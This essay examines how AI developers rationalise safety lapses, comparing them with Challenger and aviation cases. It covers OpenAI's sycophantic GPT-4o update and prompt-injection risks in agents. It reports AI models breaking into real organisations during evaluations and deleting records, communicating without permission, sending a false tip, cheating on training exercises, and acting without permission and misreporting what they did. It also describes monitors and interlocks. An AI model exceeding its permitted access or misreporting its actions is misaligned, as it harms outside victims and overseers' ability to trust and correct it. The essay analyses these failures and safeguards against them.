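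The users' response partly passes the test of a good reason, because OpenAI would probably have held the update back if users had disliked it. But people tend to like flattery, so a trial of the model's popularity could not reveal flattery as a fault. The trial was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and judged such trials by the same kind of ratings.

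The testers were in a similar position to the NASA engineers who were worried but had no numbers. The testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Testers probably often feel that something is slightly off. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in under a year, and it doesn't say how many went well despite similar comments. Without that number, we can't tell whether it was careless to overrule the testers this time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered overruling them the biggest mistake. The reason for doing so looks more like a bad one that people sincerely believed than an excuse, although a delay would have done little harm, because the previous version still worked.

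OpenAI had let certain safety tests block a launch, but had handled general behaviour less formally. It then promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability too, even if the only evidence was an impression and the user metrics were good. It also added tests for sycophancy.

### Agents with known weaknesses

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks AI companies have accepted a more serious fault in AI agents, products that can act on a user's behalf, for example by reading email or running programs. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message, and an agent that reads them may obey them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which summarises Rehberger's essay, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge such weaknesses but release agents anyway because of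 competition.

Rehberger's main argument, quoted in Willison (2025), is that companies let unreliable AI output trigger important actions, that this usually goes well, and that people then relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security. Willison had the same worry, and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it had caused serious economic harm.

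A record without attacks is even weaker evidence of safety than a run of safe shuttle flights. Every launch put the same kind of strain on the O-rings, but attackers choose when to strike. They have little reason to attack an agent that few people use and that can't reach anything valuable. Attacks become more profitable as companies give agents access to bank accounts and business files, so the record without attacks comes from a time when the danger was lower.

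Nearly all software has known flaws, and a company can justify releasing a flawed agent if it limits what the agent can do and tells customers about the risk. Rehberger's charge is most serious where a company removes a precaution because nothing has gone wrong. To prove that a company did this, we would need to see its successive decisions about how much human checking to require and its reasons for each. His essay describes a plausible mechanism, but we can't learn from it how many companies have done this.

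The main incidents of 2026 also differed from the attacks he feared, because they happened during the companies' own tests and training, without an outside attacker. But they support his more general point about quiet periods. At Anthropic, the first known break-in happened in January, and the company continued to believe for months that its tests were safe.

### Tests that nobody had checked

Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can break into computers, to decide which safeguards they need. In these tests, it gives a model a fictional target, tells the model it has no internet access, and turns off the safeguards that customers' versions have. In some tests built by an outside company, Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models got into the systems of real organisations. In one case, a model downloaded users' data and deleted records.

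Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic later found another from January. According to Anthropic, neither company knew that the machines were online, because they had misunderstood each other about how the tests were set up. This resembles one of the obstacles Barry Turner described, in which several people each have part of the information and nobody puts it together. If Anthropic's account is right, nobody made an excuse for the open connection, because nobody had noticed it.

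But either company could have noticed. Anthropic lists several checks that would have helped, including testing the connection beforehand and watching the models' activity live. It had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of these had led to a break-in. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 per cent of those runs, the chance of including any of the six would have been about 6 per cent. A sample with no break-ins would therefore have been weak evidence that none had happened.

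*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and paused most new product features. The company admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those built by outside companies. Its July report suggests why, noting that a test in which everything is fictional "may appear to be low-risk". People who assume a test is low-risk see no reason to check it, so they don't need an excuse for not checking.

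The company did have one relevant warning, as it had already described milder forms of the models' behaviour in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These included a willingness to do harm to finish a task and a habit of reading evidence in whatever way let the task continue. Anthropic had a sound reason to turn off the safeguards, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. As it says, that is safe only if the test is properly sealed off. The exception was justified at first, but nobody made sure that the test was still sealed off.

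The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in filtering lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed it. The gap breached an important standard for 11 months, but it was apparently an error rather than the result of an excuse.

The closest thing to an excuse in Anthropic's own account is how reviewers handled warnings about the exercises used to train its models. By spring 2026, staff were creating exercises faster than the company could check them. Automated monitors flagged exercises that rewarded cheating or could not be solved honestly, and a person then had to decide what to do. Reviewers, working under production pressure, dismissed some flags as false alarms, and faulty exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic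 suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents. The reviewers had a standard, a warning and a reason for carrying on. But some alarms really are false, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the dismissals were mistaken. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

Anthropic has also withdrawn part of its first explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. The first explanation was more favorable to Anthropic, which sells these models, but the company had wanted to publish quickly and corrected the account when it knew more.

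### Waiting for more facts

After one of its internal agents broke into an Australian statistics portal, OpenAI waited before telling the victim. The agent was researching public spending on medicine on 18 June 2026 when it got into the portal, which belongs to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached some files that were not public, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

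OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it began searching the records of billions of earlier runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs OpenAI's response from papers that an Australian minister released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours.

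AI Central counts 84 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to find the breach, then chose to wait at least 29 more. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI waited because it hoped to establish more facts before contacting anyone affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

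Some checking was sensible, because a company that reports every suspicion at once could send people chasing breaches that never happened. But Services Australia was better placed to find many of the facts, because it had the portal's own logs. Its staff began testing OpenAI's claim on a Monday, and by Tuesday evening they had confirmed the weakness and taken the portal offline. They could have done this a month earlier. By comparison, Anthropic identified its incidents and three days later contacted the organisations its models had broken into, although it still misunderstood what had happened. OpenAI could have given Kwon's reason on any of the 29 days, since there are always more facts to learn.

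No rule limited how long OpenAI could wait to disclose an incident. In early September its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By 18 September OpenAI, which had taken about 20 business days to send the email to Australia, had promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

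The delay looks like an excuse, but probably not an attempt to hide the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, so OpenAI could have hidden it by saying nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

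Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify victims immediately and give them regular updates. Anthropic was slower to disclose a later case than it had been in July. AI Central reports that Anthropic took nine days to tell the police after discovering on 28 September that one of its models had sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website.

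### Stopping before harm, and after it

Some of the companies' decisions are evidence against a pattern of growing excuses. They accepted delays, and in one case gave up a planned product, because of a warning. It matters whether they acted before anyone outside the company was harmed, because an organisation can learn from one accident and still ignore signs of the next.

| Date and company | What it stopped | What prompted the stop | Harm to outsiders by then |
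|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, OpenAI | The GPT-4o update | The behaviour of the released model | Users had already received it |
| February 2026, Anthropic | A training run, discarding three days of work | Signs that the model was learning to cheat | None that Anthropic knew of |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Changes to training exercises, for about a month | Faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them | None that Anthropic knew of |
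| July 2026, Anthropic | All cyber evaluations | OpenAI's disclosure and a search of its own records | Break-ins at several organisations |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Part of its training | The Hugging Face break-in | Break-ins, including Hugging Face |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Training and some other uses of its most capable models | A model in training gained limited internet access | None reported from this incident |
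| September 2026, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | None reported from this model |

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its records, saw the first signs of trouble and halted its cyber evaluations the same day, without waiting to be certain. But the harm had begun six months earlier, and Anthropic looked for it only because OpenAI had disclosed a failure of its own two days before. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Amodei that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted the evaluations with new precautions. Outside testers must now confirm that a test is sealed off before they run it, and monitor the model throughout.

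OpenAI's August pause also came too late for the victims, and the company had an earlier chance to act. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team noticed in late May that its models were communicating without permission, but that nobody passed on how serious this was. Staff who understood its significance could have stopped the tests weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. We don't know whether somebody explained the warning away or it never reached anyone with the authority to act, which would be structural secrecy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

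The September pause is better evidence that OpenAI had changed. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, within the 30-minute target the company had set in August, and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them that involved outside tools. It treated the event as what research on near misses calls a disaster that almost happened, when it could have recorded a small incident that its monitors had caught.

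Publicity about the Medicare breach did not directly trigger the pause, which began on 20 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) shows that Australia announced the breach on 24 September. But when the pause began, OpenAI did know that the news might come out, because it had told Services Australia ten days earlier.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to test its own defences and found previously unknown flaws, which it would probably have missed if training had continued through those days. It fixed them and resumed training on 1 October. The pause did not affect the products it was selling. Earlier in the year, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found serious gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.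 OpenAI told them it had patched every gap that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's clearest decision to stop before harm was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference, where a company would normally want to present a new model. It had promised after the GPT-4o update to let deception block a launch, and here it did, though we can't tell whether the promise affected the decision.

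A model that misleads its users is also a poor product, so safety and business interests may have favoured the same decision. OpenAI also kept the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the market, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found it more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Holding back a release also doesn't prevent the company from using the model internally. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so a strict rule about public releases would not have stopped it.

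Anthropic's stops in February and April were less dramatic but came earliest. In February it returned to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from before the model began to cheat, and changed the exercises that had taught it to cheat. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises it was using and put them back only after fixing them. Stops like these rarely come to public attention, because nothing happens afterwards. We know about them because Anthropic described them when defending its record after the July disclosures. It had an obvious reason to mention its best decisions, so we can't tell from these examples how often it noticed similar signs and carried on.

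### What insiders have said

Former employees have judged the companies more harshly than the companies judge themselves. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed in reply that OpenAI had a lot more to do. William Saunders, who had left the same team that February, said he had not wanted to work for the Titanic of AI. He told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

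Saunders's claim about theft is more useful testimony than Leike's remark, because someone with access to OpenAI's security records could check it. Leike's remark is a judgement about priorities, and Altman could agree with much of it without admitting that any particular decision was wrong.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying, wrote in support. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

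Hubinger's statement is especially credible because it was awkward for his employer and he had no resignation to justify. He and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether Anthropic is responding responsibly. A company that knows about a risk may take it because of an excuse, a good reason or an amoral calculation, so we still have to examine each decision separately.

A week before Coxon's announcement, Anthropic had published its account of times when it put safety ahead of speed, including the April freeze. The account is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic never slows down, but not to Coxon, who objected to where the race was heading rather than to any one shortcut. According to Axios, OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

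We should also be careful not to treat either the employees who leave or those who stay as typical. Those who resign in protest are likely to be among the most worried about their company's conduct, while those who stay may think better of it but also depend on the company for their pay.

### What outsiders cannot see

Casar's letter to Anthropic lists questions that the company had not fully answered. He had asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its permitted limits, whether anyone had warned Anthropic that such an incident might happen, and whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. Answers to the last two questions would show whether the open connection was an oversight that nobody noticed or whether someone had made a worse mistake by excusing a warning sign, such as a manager deciding that odd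 traffic seen by an engineer was harmless.

Anthropic also did not release the logs that Casar had requested. It said that publishing more of them could expose the organisations its models had broken into, which is some reason for caution. But the logs would also help outsiders check its claim that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents.

The Challenger investigators could read NASA's memos and question the people who wrote them. Nothing similar is public for these decisions. OpenAI has not said who wanted to launch the GPT-4o update and who wanted to wait. The papers released in Australia show what officials wrote to one another almost hour by hour, but no similar record is public of what OpenAI's staff said between 12 August and 10 September. Kwon's explanation may be accurate, but he gave it after the government had complained.

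Outsiders can't count the incidents. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, and neither had the Australian government. The number of incidents we hear about therefore depends largely on how hard a company searches its own records. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, and by October it had informed over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A long list of incidents may reflect a thorough search as much as careless work.

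Anthropic's first search in July missed a set of test runs that had also had internet access. Its staff found them in August while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. The January break-in happened in one of these runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

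## Measures that make excuses harder, and the evidence for them

The manager of the plant with the broken tank alarm first had to find a reason to keep filling the tank, and after weeks without an accident, that reason became a precedent. Some safety measures make it harder to find an acceptable reason, while others stop people from reusing an old one. Researchers have tested ways of making people question their reasons, but mostly on students. The evidence on stopping people from relying on precedents comes mainly from the history of aviation and spaceflight.

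### Having to answer for a decision

After a disaster, people often call for more accountability, so that decision-makers expect to have to justify themselves. Whether this helps depends on when they learn that they will have to do so, and to whom. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that people think more self-critically if they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a judgement than about the result.

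*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment that suggests why the conditions of accountability matter. People who knew their audience's opinion, and had not yet committed themselves, moved towards it. Those who didn't know it tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it.

If head office asks the plant manager in the fifth week why he is still filling the tank, he will probably just get better at defending the gauge readings. If he had known in the first week that an engineer he didn't know would question him, he might have asked how often gauges stick. NASA's engineers answered to several levels of review before every launch, but by then they had usually approved similar damage before, so in each review they were also defending their own record.

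Philip Tetlock said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) were more positive in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*. They covered 266 experiments and found that accountability had many good effects on how individuals decide, but warned that the results don't always apply to public institutions. The results may not apply to companies either. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable over what was most accurate.

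Thinking harder can also make a judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict a man's university grades from the number of hours he studied each week. Some also read irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis, and these facts made their predictions less extreme. The effect was stronger among students who expected to justify their answers. These students also made more use of relevant extra facts, so accountability led them to consider more information but didn't help them tell which of it mattered. If a launch review requires an answer to every question, reviewers could give too little weight to the one measurement that ought to stop the launch.

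In the most direct recent test, *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) studied how people judge someone whose unfairness benefits them. Participants were told that they had made about twice as many typing mistakes as another player. In one version, a "decider" then fined them 25 pence and the other player 75. People tend to judge such a decider too kindly. Explaining this bias to participants and telling them to judge by fairness removed it. But in three experiments with 2,239 people, having to justify their judgements made no difference, and a fifth experiment found no benefit from combining the two measures. The accountability was weak, like that of many workplace forms, because no outsider checked the answers and nothing happened if they were poor.

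### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to make it easier to voice doubts before a project starts. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes how the leader tells a team that its plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, including any that would normally seem impolite. They then read the reasons out one at a time, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one session, a man who had been silent through a long meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on military planners' laptops. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

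In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. This stops them from looking for reasons to carry on, because for a few minutes the clever answer is the one that explains the failure. It also lets people raise doubts without having to prove them. The Thiokol engineers had to prove theirs the night before the Challenger launch.

As Collins points out in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they took it as certain than when they considered it only possible. The study does not support Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30 per cent, because nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of ten is no better at foreseeing a failure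 if the extra three are far-fetched.

Later studies tested the premortem. Collins summarises one from 2010 in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages alone or its advantages and disadvantages together. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found that the exercise lowered confidence among 53 students, compared with imagining success or doing an unrelated task. Lower confidence is useful only if the plan deserves it, and neither study shows that it did. After the students in the 2010 study thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A manager could therefore finish the exercise feeling that he had dealt with a danger he had only discussed.

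In the best experiment on premortems in engineering, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers assessed a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed, and a panel of experts judged the results. According to Collins, the premortem teams found more risks that were both plausible and original, and were better at spotting the dangers that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. However, each team had four to six people, so the experiment compared only about 20 teams. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, also judged premortems favourably after reviewing 39 of them at the Savannah River Site, but these were practitioners judging their own method, with no comparison group.

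Finding a risk doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. NASA had a long written record of what might go wrong with the O-rings. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams on a year-long project. On average, the teams listed 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons involved excessive complexity, yet surprisingly few teams made their game simpler.

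### Reporting what nearly went wrong

A near miss can count as a success if only the people involved know about it. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

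The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts read the report, contact the sender if they need to know more, and remove anything that would identify the people involved. They send warnings about urgent hazards and put a selection of reports in a public database.

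The FAA will normally not fine people or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if they sent a report within ten days, had no recent violations, and broke the rule inadvertently. This protects a pilot who misread an altitude, but not one who deliberately skipped a check because it had always seemed a waste of time. The system therefore gives less protection to people who make excuses than to people who make errors, although colleagues can still report what they saw.

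The system has received about two million reports, so people evidently trust it. Those reports have also led to specific warnings about confusing charts, equipment or procedures. The number of accidents the system has prevented is much harder to estimate. American airline travel has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also introduced better engines, ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance equipment and new crew training over the same years.

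The number of reports can't show whether flying is getting safer. If reports of skipped checks double, crews may be skipping twice as many checks or may have become twice as willing to say so. A crew that has come to see skipping the check as normal won't think to report it. Reporting therefore works best early, while somebody still finds the deviation strange. After that, automatic records are needed to detect it, such as the flight data that revealed how often business jet crews skipped their checks.

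### People who can say no

After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the accident board recommended that the people responsible for the shuttle's budget and schedule should no longer set its technical requirements or grant any waivers of them. NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, and an engineering centre that could run its own tests, which the safety staff could not do in 1986.

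When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the fuel tank and missed the spacecraft. Before Columbia, NASA might have called this a safe flight. This time it grounded the fleet for almost a year to change the tank.

The new authority faced a harder test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch because foam could still come off other parts of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could inspect the shuttle in orbit and, if it was damaged, wait on the International Space Station for rescue. He also thought that more delay would create dangerous schedule pressure later. The two officials did not appeal, because they accepted that the main danger was to the shuttle, not its crew. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

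So the officials could object independently but had no veto. Their objection still had an effect, because Griffin had to hear it, answer it and take responsibility in public. In 1986, the people in charge of the Challenger launch never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. NASA also changed its plan when Griffin's reason no longer applied, which people making excuses don't do. A shuttle visiting the Hubble telescope could not reach the space station, so the crew of the 2009 repair mission would have had nowhere to wait, and NASA kept a second shuttle ready on another launch pad.

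The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights before the reforms, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68 per cent.

The old habit also returned elsewhere in the agency. On 9 July 2013 the astronaut Luca Parmitano finished a spacewalk with water in his helmet, and the team put it down to a leaking drink bag. A week later he went out again, and more than a litre of water collected around his head and covered his nose. He had to feel his way back to the airlock. NASA's investigators found that staff had come to see small amounts of water in helmets as normal, and that controllers had been reluctant to start a formal investigation because it took so much work. The people who noticed the water thought they already knew where it came from, so there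 was no dispute for the independent authority to settle.

### Limits set before anyone wants to break them

People who set a limit in advance don't yet know which answer will be convenient. When reviewers measure each case against the last one they accepted, small allowances add up, as they did with the worn machine part. With a fixed limit, reviewers can still excuse one case, but they measure the next one against the same limit.

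Medical research provides some evidence that registering a trial's main measure in advance works. Researchers who run a trial can be tempted to announce whichever result is favourable. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large American trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering that measure in advance, only two did. The difference is large, though part of it may be because standard treatment had improved, making it harder for a new drug to do better.

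Researchers in the same field still get round such a limit. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had said they would measure. Only nine had reported everything correctly. The others had left out outcomes or added new ones without saying so, and several journals defended the changes when the team complained. A registered plan still makes such changes visible to anyone who compares it with the published paper.

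NASA's rules allowed waivers, so nobody had to hide the change. Officials used one for the booster joint's design, and then one for each of six launches in a row. Organisations need waivers, because some limits are wrong and some emergencies are real. But they can make each waiver expire after one use, require new evidence for the next, and have it approved by someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. A sixth waiver would then be harder to get than the first, whereas at NASA it seems to have been easier. No experiment has compared these rules with ordinary waivers, so the case for them rests on the accident record and the arithmetic of how small allowances add up.

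### Checks on AI developers

AI developers and governments have adopted or proposed versions of most of these measures. These versions differ in how far along they are and in who could stop the work under each.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI pledged them in September, but had not given the full promised access by December | The company |
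| Safety cases before training continues | OpenAI has proposed them, but calls full ones an aspiration | The company |
| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | The company |
| Illinois audits | Start in 2028 | Depends on who acts on the findings |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Able to delay releases since 2024 | The committee, for releases |

Embedded evaluators come closest to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend, because they could question staff before a decision. But staff will gradually learn what a permanent evaluator thinks, and the 1989 experiment suggests that people tailor their arguments to an audience whose views they know. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists similar design choices for intelligence agencies, including whether analysts answer to people whose views they know and whether those people are collaborative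 or adversarial. Routine answers would probably be less likely to satisfy evaluators who change regularly and choose their own questions.

American nuclear plants have had government inspectors based on site since the late 1970s, and the regulator can order a shutdown. Those inspectors had more power than AI evaluators will start with, yet there was still a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold the pressure. The previous autumn, the regulator's staff had drafted an order that would have closed the plant for inspection by the end of December, but they agreed to let it run until February.

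If a developer needs a safety case before it can continue training, it has to wait until it can argue that continuing is safe. But the quality of that argument depends on whether the people making it are prepared to conclude that continuing isn't safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork, because they assumed that 30 years of successful flying showed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

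On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies can leave the accord without breaking any law, but it could still make a lapse more embarrassing because each company has now said publicly that it should have these controls.

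The Illinois audits will not be legally required until 2028, and several generations of models may appear before then. Audits are also good at showing whether a company followed its own policy, but much less good at showing whether that policy was strict enough. A company that relaxes a threshold the month before an audit can still pass.

OpenAI's safety committee is the only item in the table that gives anyone other than the company's managers the power to call a halt. It resembles NASA's technical authority but has a stronger formal position, because it can delay a release and not just object to one. Its stated power covers releases, but not the use of models inside the company.

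### Can people rationalise the new rules too?

NASA held reviews, filled in forms and obtained waivers before it launched Challenger. Barkett and colleagues conclude that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough, because organisations drift while following the rules they have. The Nimrod's safety case and the water in Parmitano's helmet support this conclusion. People could also turn a premortem or an audit into a formality, as they have done with reviews.

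But some rules are harder than others for one person to get around alone. If the plant requires a written risk assessment before anyone fills the tank without an alarm, a manager who wants to carry on will write one, and by the fifth week he will be copying it from the fourth. If the plant has an interlock, a switch that cuts power to the pump whenever the alarm is out of order, he can't restore the power by arguing that the gauge is good enough. He could have an electrician bypass the switch, as the Chernobyl operators disabled their safety systems, but he would need another person's help and would leave a wire that anybody could see.

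OpenAI's new monitoring is partway to an interlock. In September 2026 it raised an alarm within minutes when a model in training reached the internet, but people then took hours to stop the run. If the alarm had stopped the run automatically, nobody would have had to decide whether it was serious. False alarms would also stop runs, though, and staff who lose a day's work to one every week will want to make the monitor less sensitive. Somebody outside the training team would have to control that setting, or the team would make excuses for lowering the sensitivity instead of for letting a run continue.

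NASA's history is also evidence that some procedures last. The shuttle's software testers kept their standards while the engineers who reviewed the boosters let theirs slip. Finding a fault counted as success for the testers, but for the booster engineers it could delay the next launch. This is one comparison within one agency, and software errors are easier to reproduce than damage to a rubber ring, but it suggests that it matters what a checker gets credit for.

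A new safeguard can create a new excuse. A developer with outside evaluators on site can say that experts saw everything and raised no objection, much as each NASA official could rely on the signatures before his own. The evaluators can make this excuse harder to use by publishing what the company did not let them see and which questions they had no time to examine, so that their silence on a model is no longer taken as approval.
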